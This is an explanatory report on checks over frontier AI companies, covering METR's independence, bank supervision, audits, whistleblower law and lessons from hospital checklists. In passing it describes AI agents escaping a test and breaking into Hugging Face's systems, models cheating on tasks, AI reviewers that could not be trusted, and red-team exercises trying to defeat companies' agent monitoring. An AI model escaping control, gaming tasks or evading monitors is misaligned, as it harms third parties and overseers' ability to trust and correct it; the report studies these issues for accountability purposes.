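METR is better placed than most auditors because it refuses money from AI companies. If it lost Anthropic's goodwill, it would lose access but would not go bankrupt. It has also become less dependent on any one donor. In August 2026, according to METR's *Updates*, it announced commitments of about $71 million, raised over six months.

Social ties are harder to measure. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that if METR had to meet the standards set for accountants, it would probably have to recuse itself from reviewing Anthropic. He also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away whatever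 authority METR has.

Career prospects can also influence an evaluator. During the acceleration assessment, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this, and a colleague without the same conflict reviewed that person's work. That was a sensible precaution, but the problem is likely to recur, because the people who know enough to evaluate Anthropic will often be people it would like to hire.

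METR's statements about its May 2026 report are more worrying. That report, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, examined the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. Each company also received a private report. According to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, which reproduces METR's summary, the companies could approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control. METR nevertheless said it had held back some claims that were unflattering to the companies.

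This differs from redaction, where METR can list what a company has removed and readers can complain about it. Only the evaluator knows if it has softened its own report to keep a good relationship with the company. METR deserves credit for admitting it, but the admission supports Gyges' view that a company can influence a reviewer without using its formal powers.

Gyges is right that METR cannot make Anthropic do anything, but its reviews don't fit the idea that it is too friendly to be useful. In May it plainly rejected Anthropic's reasoning on automated research. In November it said that the company's public wording had been less informative than the private version, and that most of the best evidence was missing. It also acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies. A captured reviewer would probably have done none of this. However, readers can't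 know how many similar criticisms METR decided not to publish.

### Supervisors inside banks

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited bank supervision as a precedent in the September essay in which he promised embedded evaluators. American regulators have long placed supervisors inside the largest banks, where they see internal documents and meet managers regularly. Unlike METR, these supervisors have legal authority, and the bank cannot remove them. The experience of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises many of the biggest banks, shows that even this may not be enough.

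In 2009 William Dudley, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia, to find out why the New York Fed's supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim interviewed staff and found that they deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. Seeking consensus weakened their findings. One person told him they had seen supervisors begin to side with the bank they oversaw within three weeks of starting the job.

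Beim recommended hiring experts who would speak up. In 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. According to Segarra, her superiors pressed her to change that finding and dismissed her after about seven months. The New York Fed denied that it dismissed her because of the finding, and a judge dismissed her lawsuit. But she had secretly recorded many hours of meetings, and in some of them supervisors seemed very reluctant to challenge the bank.

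Supervisors can also fail without any sympathy for the bank. In 2014 the Federal Reserve Board's inspector general found that New York Fed staff had seen a need to examine JPMorgan Chase's chief investment office several years earlier but never did. That office lost more than $6 billion on derivatives in 2012. The inspector general partly blamed turnover among the supervisors, which had left the team with much less knowledge of the office.

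Those findings support opposite policies on rotating supervisors. Moving them between banks every few years makes it harder for them to grow too close to one bank's managers, but it also wastes what they have learned about that bank. METR might handle this by keeping some people at Anthropic for a long time and having colleagues who have never worked there review their conclusions. Beim's report also suggests asking the embedded staff privately whether their own managers have ever discouraged a finding.

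METR publishes its reports, whereas bank supervisors usually keep their findings about individual banks secret. Outsiders can therefore criticise a weak METR report straight away, without waiting for a crisis or a leaked recording. Heavy redaction removes much of this advantage, and METR has no legal powers to make up for it.

### Other companies and compulsory audits

Readers know more about the weaknesses in Anthropic's arguments than in other companies' partly because Anthropic has let METR examine more of them. METR's list of publications contains no comparable review of a risk report by OpenAI, Google or Meta, although all three joined its cross-company exercise. Other organisations may have reviewed these three companies' safety work. The lack of criticism from METR is not evidence that the companies' arguments are better than Anthropic's.

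OpenAI has given METR a good deal of access in other ways. Before releasing GPT-5 in 2025, it answered METR's "assurance checklist", and METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says those answers made METR more confident that its test results were not misleading. METR also evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in 2026. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. In March, it had published the results of a similar exercise at Anthropic. These exercises tested systems and did not assess a company's argument that the remaining danger is acceptable.

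In each of these cases, the company could have refused. But an Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it is the first American state law to require this.

Compulsory audits would reach the companies that currently invite the least scrutiny. How much they achieve will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors, as it did in Gujarat, and on how soon the auditors report. METR published its two reviews of Anthropic's August report 97 and 113 days after the date the report covered, and by then Anthropic had released newer models. An annual audit could lag considerably more, particularly if METR is right that Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

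An auditor also needs a definite standard to check against. Anthropic's threshold, an acceleration of roughly two, would be hard to audit because defensible analyses of the same benchmark scores gave values from 1.1 to 2.9. A company could choose whichever method put it below the threshold. That would be harder if developers had to publish their measurement method before they knew the result, and if the auditor then repeated the calculation from the original data.

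Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. A legal right of access would address the objection that a company can withdraw its invitation to evaluators, and it would matter most just after a bad review.

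## Dissent by employees of AI companies

Employees of AI companies can see much of the evidence that outside reviewers such as METR have to ask for. How safely they can use it depends on their contracts, their employers' procedures and the law. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit papers to take away departing employees' equity unless they promised never to criticise the company. Employees speak more freely now, and in 2026 more than 1,300 of them signed a public letter about the speed of AI development. But American law still gives little protection to employees who take a warning to the public.

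### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity and asked those who left to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

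The news site Vox revealed the terms that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that he had not known about the threat to vested equity, that it embarrassed him, and that the company had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to carry out the threat. Within a week of the first story, OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises.

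The threat could deter former employees from speaking even if OpenAI never carried it out. Suppose ten former employees know about a problem, and each has a 10% chance of speaking publicly if free to do so. The chance that at least one speaks is about 65%. If the agreement cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one speaks falls to about 18%. Because the agreements were secret, outsiders could not tell whether former staff were quiet because they had no complaints or because they had signed one.

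Whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements were illegally restrictive. In August, Grassley (2024), a Republican senator, wrote to Altman that the agreements might be stopping employees from exercising their legal right to talk to regulators.

### The right to warn

In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to accept four principles:

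1. A company will not ban criticism of its handling of risks, or punish critics by withholding money they have earned.
2. It will give current and former staff a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will let them raise concerns publicly too, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against those who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

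According to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed, and pointed to its anonymous hotline and its board's safety committee. Google DeepMind did not immediately comment.

Companies have moved furthest on the first principle. OpenAI had already dropped its exit terms. Anthropic had put similar terms in some severance agreements, and said in July 2024 that it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. On the second, companies have set up anonymous channels, but the reports mostly go to their own staff. No company appears to have accepted the fourth. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, employees may report to government agencies, but the policy still distinguishes raising a concern from revealing trade secrets. The most persuasive evidence that a model is dangerous will often be confidential, so employees who follow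 the rules can voice their concerns publicly but often cannot share the evidence behind them.

### Where a concern goes

OpenAI opened its anonymous Integrity Line in April 2024, while the exit terms were still in force. The October 2024 version of its policy forbids staff to try to identify anyone who uses the line. That version handled misconduct separately from disagreement with business or policy decisions, although a worry about releasing a model could easily fall into the second category. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the industry, reports that OpenAI has since made AI safety concerns a separate category, with examples such as gaps in red-teaming. The compliance team coordinates the reports, and subject experts and senior leaders review them. OpenAI has also introduced timelines for replying. Concerns may reach the board's safety committee but don't have to.

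Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists three ways for staff to raise concerns: an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its models, a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anonymous reports go to the responsible scaling officer. The October 2024 version of the policy made the officer responsible for updating the board on substantial breaches, and let staff bypass the officer with complaints about the officer's own conduct. AIWI notes that the anonymous channel covers only breaches of the policy. An employee who thinks the policy itself is too weak would have to use the general forum.

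Google DeepMind publishes less about its arrangements. In a November 2025 survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), the company cited Google's public code of conduct and said that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. The code applies to all of Google and deals mainly with ordinary misconduct.

All these channels let employees raise concerns, but none clearly requires a senior official to answer the employee's argument in writing, as the NRC does when its staff dissent.

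Going straight to the board can also be risky for employees. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024, had sent board members a memo about weak security. He says the company told him that the memo was the reason it dismissed him instead of warning him. Zvi found his account credible in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to the dismissal.

### Dangers that break no rule

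Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report lawbreaking. They work fairly well for financial fraud, which is illegal, but badly for AI, because a company can often build and test a dangerous model without breaking any rule. A Boeing engineer who had gone to the authorities about MCAS's reliance on a single sensor might likewise have had no offence to report.

Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who foresaw the attack on Hugging Face and warned the government. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but protections for private employees generally cover reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing.

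California's SB 53, according to the text published by FindLaw, protects some employees of AI developers when they warn the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a superior or colleague with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". That means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control.

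LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a warning about danger to 49 people would not be protected, whereas New York protects warnings about serious danger to even one person. An engineer who notices that a model behaves strangely can rarely predict how many people it might hurt. The damage at Hugging Face was probably far below the threshold, so an employee who had predicted it accurately might not have been protected. They would have had to argue that such an attack could have been much worse.

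Only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" get this protection, and nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read that phrase. It might cover everyone in information security or just a small safety team. Early drafts also covered contractors and board members, but late amendments removed them (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). Excluding contractors leaves a serious gap because AI companies often hire them to red-team models. Outside evaluators are not protected either.

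Other employees have a partial workaround. The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and forbids them to make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risks. Breaking either rule is illegal, so any employee who reports it has the ordinary protection for whistleblowers. Staff can therefore help to enforce a company's own promises, although this also gives the company a reason to promise less.

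Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for the risk staff. They have to send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who raised the concern, and share concerns and responses at least every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing. This makes it much harder for a middle manager to keep a warning from senior leaders, as Marshall's managers did before the Challenger launch. However, LawAI warns that a company could often guess who wrote an anonymous report, and the law does not stop it from trying to find out.

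Retaliation is also hard to prove. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies, and outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 helps with such disputes. Once an employee shows that a protected warning probably contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a trivial sum for these companies, but an employee can also sue for damages.

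A warning may prompt no action even when the employee who raises it is well protected. The attorney general has no clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law, and needs staff who can judge technical claims. The office has said it is hiring an AI expert, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*.

### Europe and Congress

In November 2025 the European Commission's AI Office opened an online tool for reporting suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. People can use it anonymously and still receive updates and answer follow-up questions. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected those who report such breaches. The directive is broader than SB 53 in several ways. It covers contractors, shareholders and job applicants, and gives some protection to relatives, which matters in AI because couples often work for rival companies. Whoever receives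 a report must normally give feedback within three months. Most importantly, the directive protects people who go public if nobody took appropriate action on their earlier reports or if the danger is imminent. This protection is close to the fourth request in the right-to-warn letter.

The EU's whistleblower directive covers only reports of actual or likely breaches of EU law. But the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring such a risk can itself be a breach. The directive would probably not help an engineer in San Francisco much, because a European court could do little about a dismissal under a Californian contract.

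The strongest American proposal is the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger, whether or not it involves deaths or a broken law. Federal workers have been covered by the same standard for decades. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections, this time including contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, also contains whistleblower protections.

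Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were also negotiating a bill that would let the government block unsafe models but would override state AI laws. If the bill overrode SB 53's whistleblower section without replacing it, employees could have less protection than they do now. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups cited whistleblowers' accounts in a September letter to the Senate, but their minimum demands were binding standards, compulsory audits and respect for state laws, with whistleblower protection listed among other measures that deserved attention. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

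### A letter the bosses signed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its only request was that the US government support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories argued that AI might soon improve faster than anyone could understand or control, and that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone. They did not ask for an immediate pause or for any action by their own employers.

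That made it easy for managers to support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and co-founder Jared Kaplan signed the letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies, Zvi reported in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

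The letter is therefore weak evidence that AI companies tolerate dissent. It was useful because it showed each signatory how many others shared the worry. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed partly because it would help to establish "common knowledge" that companies might need to coordinate. Another letter that year put more pressure on employers. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their companies not to loosen limits on military uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

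Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, partly in response to the July letter, while they investigated their models' break-ins. But OpenAI also told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

### Speaking up or leaving

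On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced his resignation on social media. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that could improve itself. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his equity would have vested. His first post had over 115 million views within about a day. Two senior researchers still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed parts of his account. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Amodei said "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", in a reply quoted by paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

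Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR, and Josh Engels, another researcher, made the same move in September. Benton writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He wants companies to disclose more about their progress and near misses, and to submit to independent assessment.

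In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that members of a failing organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit puts pressure on managers but does not tell them what is wrong. It can also weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go. But managers listen more carefully to people who might leave, and AI companies find experienced researchers hard to replace.

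Employees who speak up internally can show managers the most evidence, because they can use confidential data and keep collecting it. But outsiders learn nothing, and managers can get used to the complaint. Hirschman described how doubters in the White House during the Vietnam War became official dissenters, whose views colleagues could predict and therefore discount. The head of Israel's devil's advocate unit had much the same problem.

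Hubinger and Marks spoke publicly while still working at Anthropic. They could not publish its internal data, but they could confirm that Coxon's fears were common there, and they will see what the company does next. Speaking out while employed depends on the employer's tolerance, and employers can more easily tolerate criticism when the chief executive largely agrees with it. Public criticism of a particular release that Amodei had approved would test that tolerance more.

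Coxon's resignation attracted far more attention, and giving up equity made his sincerity hard to doubt. But it revealed little new evidence about Anthropic's conduct. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety, but worried about what the pressure to race would lead it to do. He also lost access to the company's work, and because the leading models change every few months, his knowledge will soon be out of date. Later that month Amodei called for the industry to slow down, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Companies had also just disclosed more break-ins by AI agents, so these events can't be attributed to Coxon's resignation alone.

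Employees have good reason to raise concerns inside the company first, because they can use all their evidence there. But managers have more reason to respond if employees can safely take their concerns outside. A legal right to go public after an inadequate answer could therefore help even employees who never use it.

Benton's move to METR may avoid some of the usual drawbacks of leaving. METR has a team working inside Anthropic, so he could regain some access to the company's evidence without depending on Anthropic for his salary. He also knows where Anthropic's safety work is weak. Anthropic could still redact what he found, and METR would need someone else to check his judgements of former colleagues, including Hubinger, who used to manage him. Anthropic's safety team now has one fewer person who can object before the company makes a decision.

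## Hospitals as a test of whether the practices transfer to AI companies

Hospitals have spent years copying safety practices from aviation and nuclear power, and researchers have measured the results unusually well. In a 2009 trial, deaths after surgery fell by almost half when eight hospitals introduced a checklist. When hospitals across Ontario adopted checklists at about the same time, deaths hardly changed. The reasons for the difference matter to AI companies that would copy such practices, because their work resembles flying even less than surgery does.

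### A checklist in eight hospitals

The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team confirms aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating theatre. Some items are technical, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Others make people talk to each other. Everyone gives their name and role, and the surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each go over what might go wrong.

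Haynes, Weiser and colleagues introduced the surgical safety checklist at hospitals in eight cities, from Seattle to Ifakara in rural Tanzania (*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, 2009). They followed 3,733 patients before the change and 3,955 after it. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%. Each hospital had a local project leader and the support of its managers, and adapted the checklist to its own routine.

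The trial had no comparison group, and staff knew that researchers were studying them, which may have made them more careful. One hospital's results also make it hard to say how the checklist worked. Its teams carried out all six safety steps the researchers tracked in 94% of patients, both before and after the checklist was introduced, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork could explain the drop, but so could something unrelated to the checklist.

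### Almost no change in Ontario

From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical safety checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after each hospital adopted the checklist. The risk of death went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the risk of complications from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, although hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations.

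The result for deaths is compatible with anything from a 20% fall in the odds to a 3% rise, so it rules out a halving but not a smaller benefit. If the checklist caused all of the measured fall, it saved about 64 lives in three months.

### Why the results differed

Atul Gawande, a surgeon whose research team helped develop the checklist, thought the Ontario study was too small and measured results too soon. He also pointed out in *When checklists work and when they don't* that it included many operations that hardly anyone dies from, such as eye surgery. These points are fair reasons to doubt that the checklist did nothing, but they don't explain why the large effect disappeared. Among patients who stayed in hospital, the risk of death started at 1.71%, slightly above the rate in the 2009 trial, and fell only to 1.58%. Haynes and colleagues had also started counting in the first week of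 use, and the Ontario researchers got similar results with longer and shorter intervals.

Gawande was more persuasive in arguing that many teams were not really using the checklist. Almost all British hospitals had reported adopting it, but observers found that teams followed its critical elements in only 9% of cases. Møller, Sørensen and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?*, found a similar gap when they watched video of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital. The teams had covered 47% of the items aloud at the right time, but the medical records showed 89% as done. Staff had agreed to the filming, so they may do less when they are not being filmed. An auditor who read only the records would have rated the department highly, just as the Navy's auditors would have found complete paperwork for the weak submarine steel.

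Lucian Leape, a former surgeon and patient-safety pioneer, thought Ontario had treated a social change as a simple one. In *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), published by the US government patient-safety site PSNet, he said that the checklist's real purpose is to make everyone in the room feel responsible for safety. That is difficult where people regard the surgeon as captain of the ship. All but four of the Ontario hospitals provided some education or made some other special effort, but the ministry did not require teams to train together. Of the 92 hospitals that supplied copies of their checklists, 79 used a standard national version.

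In *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014) replied that their critics had hardly considered a simpler explanation, that the checklist works less well than the first trial suggested. They noted that the combined effect of the checklist's items would be too small to halve deaths. Earlier research had also suggested that even perfect care would prevent far fewer than half of surgical deaths.

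A Norwegian trial supports a position between the two sides. Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) introduced the checklist to five surgical specialties at two hospitals in random order, and reported the results in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Complications fell from 19.9% to 12.4% of all operations, and to 11.5% where the team completed every part. Deaths fell from 1.6% to 1.0%, but this could have been due to chance. With only five specialties, other changes during the ten months could have affected the result, though the researchers adjusted for several of them. PSNet attributed the success to the structured way the checklist was introduced. The checklist probably reduces complications when hospitals introduce it carefully, though perhaps by less than the early trials found. Requiring hospitals to report that they use it seems to achieve much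 less.

### Teaching surgical teams to speak up

The Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, tried something more thorough. It adapted the airlines' crew training and closed operating theatres for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could attend together. They learned to challenge one another about risks and to hold briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards. Trainers spent two months preparing with each hospital and then coached its staff by telephone for a year.

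Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010), in *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, compared 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 that were still waiting for it. The surgical death rate fell by 18% at the trained hospitals and 7% at the others. But the trained group started with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the untrained group with 15, and both ended at 14. The trained hospitals had more room to improve, and hospitals often do better after a bad year anyway. Managers had also chosen their training dates partly by how ready their hospitals were. After matching hospitals with similar starting points, the researchers still found that the death rate fell about 50% more with training. The training probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

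A much shorter course made no measurable difference. *Improving Anesthesiologists’ Ability to Speak Up in the Operating Room* (2016) reports a randomised experiment with 71 experienced anaesthetists in Boston. About half took a 50-minute workshop on speaking up. In a simulated operation afterwards, a surgeon, a nurse and a fellow anaesthetist each gave participants cause to object. Those who had taken the workshop did not speak up significantly more than the rest, although an experiment this small could have missed a modest effect. The hurdles participants mentioned most often included uncertainty about the problem, respect for the other person's experience and the repercussions they expected, the last of which a workshop can do little about.

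Nurses may have the same difficulty. *Implementation and survey evaluation of a new safety concern escalation pathway* (2025) concluded that communication training was not enough, and favoured giving nursing staff a set route for escalating concerns. It warned that some staff may still hold back even where the hospital firmly opposes retaliation.

### A hospital group that counted zero

Some hospital groups have tried to become high-reliability organisations. Genesis Health System, which served five hospitals in Iowa, reported that changes to its management and culture had cut serious safety events to zero over eight or nine years. It counted an event as serious if a departure from the accepted standard of care reached the patient and caused more than minor temporary harm.

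That would be a remarkable result, but the measure is weak. A case counted only if staff noticed the harm, reported it and agreed that the care had been substandard, and their willingness to do any of these could have changed over the years. Managers who aim for zero also give staff a reason to classify a borderline case as an unavoidable complication. Even with perfect counting, a year without a serious event would be only modest evidence. A hospital group that averages three a year will still have none in about one year out of twenty.

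### What the successful hospitals had in common

No study varied the conditions for success one at a time, so the reasons for success are partly guesswork. Local commitment is the most consistent feature. Leape describes a project in Michigan to prevent infections from the tubes that intensive-care staff insert into large veins. Each hospital's chief executive had to sign a letter promising to take part and to meet the team regularly, and the team had to include a doctor, a nurse and a hospital leader. Hospitals spent five months on training and data collection before starting. *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes results showing that the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of use to 1.4 within 18 months.

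Michigan's hospitals volunteered, so they may have been easier to change. But enthusiasm alone doesn't seem to be enough, because Ontario's early adopters, who were presumably keener, did no better than the late ones.

Michigan also had an outcome that staff could define fairly clearly and count often. Genesis relied on a judgement about the standard of care. Ontario's ministry collected figures on checklist use, and hospitals could improve those figures by ticking more boxes.

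Scotland introduced the surgical checklist over several years, with local champions at every hospital and continuing support. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes* summarises a study that linked the checklist to a 36.6% relative fall in surgical deaths. Patients who had no surgery showed no similar improvement, so better hospital care in general is a less likely explanation. But the checklist was one part of a national safety programme.

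There is less evidence on giving junior staff authority. The veterans' hospitals encouraged everyone to raise challenges, while the Boston workshop taught individuals to speak up without changing how their own hospitals would respond. The different results are consistent with junior staff needing their superiors' support, but the programmes also differed greatly in length.

### How AI companies compare

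Hospitals get far more feedback than AI companies do about the harm they most want to prevent. Even so, the Ontario researchers had nearly 1,500 deaths to analyse and could not tell whether a 9% fall was real. AI companies see many small failures, such as models cheating on tasks, but they have no series of catastrophes to show what works. They have to assume that safeguards which reduce the small failures will also help with the large ones.

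Surgeons also know why most items are on their checklist. AI researchers have no comparable list of steps that reliably stop a model from acting against its developer's wishes, and they disagree about how great that danger is. But some of the hazards they face are more ordinary. A checklist that required someone to test for an internet connection first might have caught the setup error behind the break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July 2026.

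The technology at AI companies is much less stable than at hospitals. The veterans' hospitals needed a year of coaching and Genesis needed most of a decade, but the leading AI models change every few months. A company could still be teaching staff a procedure after the model it was designed for has become outdated. A team that stops to practise may also fall behind a rival that doesn't. Rules about how managers treat an objection should last longer, since they don't depend on the model.

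Leape points out that pilots go down with their planes, whereas patients suffer almost all the harm from a hospital's mistakes. AI companies are more like hospitals in this respect. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test, the systems they broke into belonged to another company. Employees who fear a global catastrophe have a personal stake in preventing one, but the danger is less vivid to them than a crash is to a pilot.

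A disaster at one AI company could bring strict rules for the rest, so rivals have some of the shared interest that led nuclear operators to police one another. But unlike most of the nuclear utilities, AI companies compete for the same customers and researchers. They could share reports of near misses fairly easily, but letting rivals examine their research would be much harder.

The NRC can order a reactor to shut down. Governments can fine AI companies and sometimes restrict their products, but no regulator keeps inspectors inside the companies with clear authority to halt a dangerous test or training run. Ontario's experience also suggests that a weaker law, which makes companies report whether they followed a procedure, may mainly produce reports of compliance.

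AI companies do have one advantage over hospitals, because they can record nearly everything their models write and have other models read it. The Copenhagen researchers needed cameras and many hours of viewing to check 45 operations. But after the Hugging Face attack, the outside researchers could not fully trust the records or the AI reviewers. People still need to read a random sample, and to plant known faults to see what the AI reviewers miss.

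### Will the practices become rituals?

AI safety researchers have argued on online forums about whether any of these practices will transfer. Sceptics say that checklists suit aviation and medicine because people there understand the work well enough to know what to check, which is mostly not true of AI research. They warn that if a company imports expensive practices that don't fit, staff will follow them without thought, then skip steps and find that nothing bad happens, so that the safety programme itself causes normalisation of deviance.

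People can become lax about safety rules even when they know the danger well. One participant in the debate gave a second-hand account of a laboratory where trained scientists working with dangerous viruses put off replacing the filters and batteries in their protective suits. The Copenhagen videos are better evidence of the same problem.

Scholars of safety culture add that routines work partly by reminding people of dangers they face every day. The worst AI risks, however, are rare, lie mostly in the future and may mainly affect other people. Many AI researchers also come from universities or start-ups, where few people had to think about whether their work could cause serious accidents. If employees don't care about safety, audits can turn into box-ticking.

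Supporters reply that several practices don't depend on a mature science. A pilot can report a near miss without knowing what caused it, and analysts can look for the cause later. Protected dissent may be most useful when the science is unsettled, because there is no agreed standard to resolve the argument. Outside reviewers can find that a company's evidence doesn't justify its conclusion even if nobody knows the right answer, as METR did with one of Anthropic's risk reports. Some supporters add that culture takes years to change, so companies should start before their models become more dangerous.

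The sceptics are largely right about detailed technical procedures for new models, and the supporters are largely right about reporting, dissent and review. But these practices can also become rituals. A company could promptly answer every objection with a standard paragraph and report perfect compliance, much as Ontario's hospitals did.

Companies could find out by using the Norwegian design, which the Ontario researchers also recommend for testing safety practices. A company could introduce a new review procedure to its teams in random order, plant known faults in their work, and compare how many each team catches and acts on. Unlike catastrophes, planted faults would be frequent enough to count. They would reveal less about dangers that nobody has thought of, but the company would learn whether the procedure changes what people do.

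AI companies currently meet the conditions for some practices much better than for others:

| Practice | Condition it needs | Does the condition hold in AI companies? |
|---|---|---|
| Checklists | Staff know which steps prevent harm, and the work stays much the same | For routine jobs such as isolating a test from the internet, but not for judging a new model |
| Team training | Whole teams attend, coaching continues and senior people accept challenges | Companies could arrange this, but outsiders have little evidence of whether they do |
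| Near-miss reporting | Staff trust whoever receives the report, and the lessons reach other companies | Partly; anonymous channels exist but mostly lead to the company's own staff |
| Formal dissent | A senior person must answer, and the dissenter is safe from retaliation | Weakly; published policies don't clearly require a written answer, and American legal protection is narrow |
| Veto outside the project | Experts understand the hazard and don't answer for the schedule | Doubtful; the science is immature and competition affects the whole company |
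| Red team attacking a system | Others can repeat a successful attack, and engineers have time to fix the fault | Largely, though release dates limit the time |
| Red team attacking a decision | Members give their real views, and managers must respond before going ahead | Sometimes; Anthropic has invited such challenges, but managers decide how to respond |
| Peer review by rivals | Companies share the cost of an accident and can show each other their work | They share some of the cost, but commercial secrecy is a serious obstacle |
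| Independent audit | The standard is definite, and the company neither chooses nor pays the auditor | Not yet; Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, but measures of the worst risks are still disputed |
| Resident inspectors | Inspectors can see the work and stop it | No; METR's embedded evaluators can see much of Anthropic's work but cannot stop it |
| Outside investigation | Investigators choose the questions and have a legal right to the evidence | Not in the United States, where METR has relied on agreements with companies; European regulators can demand information |
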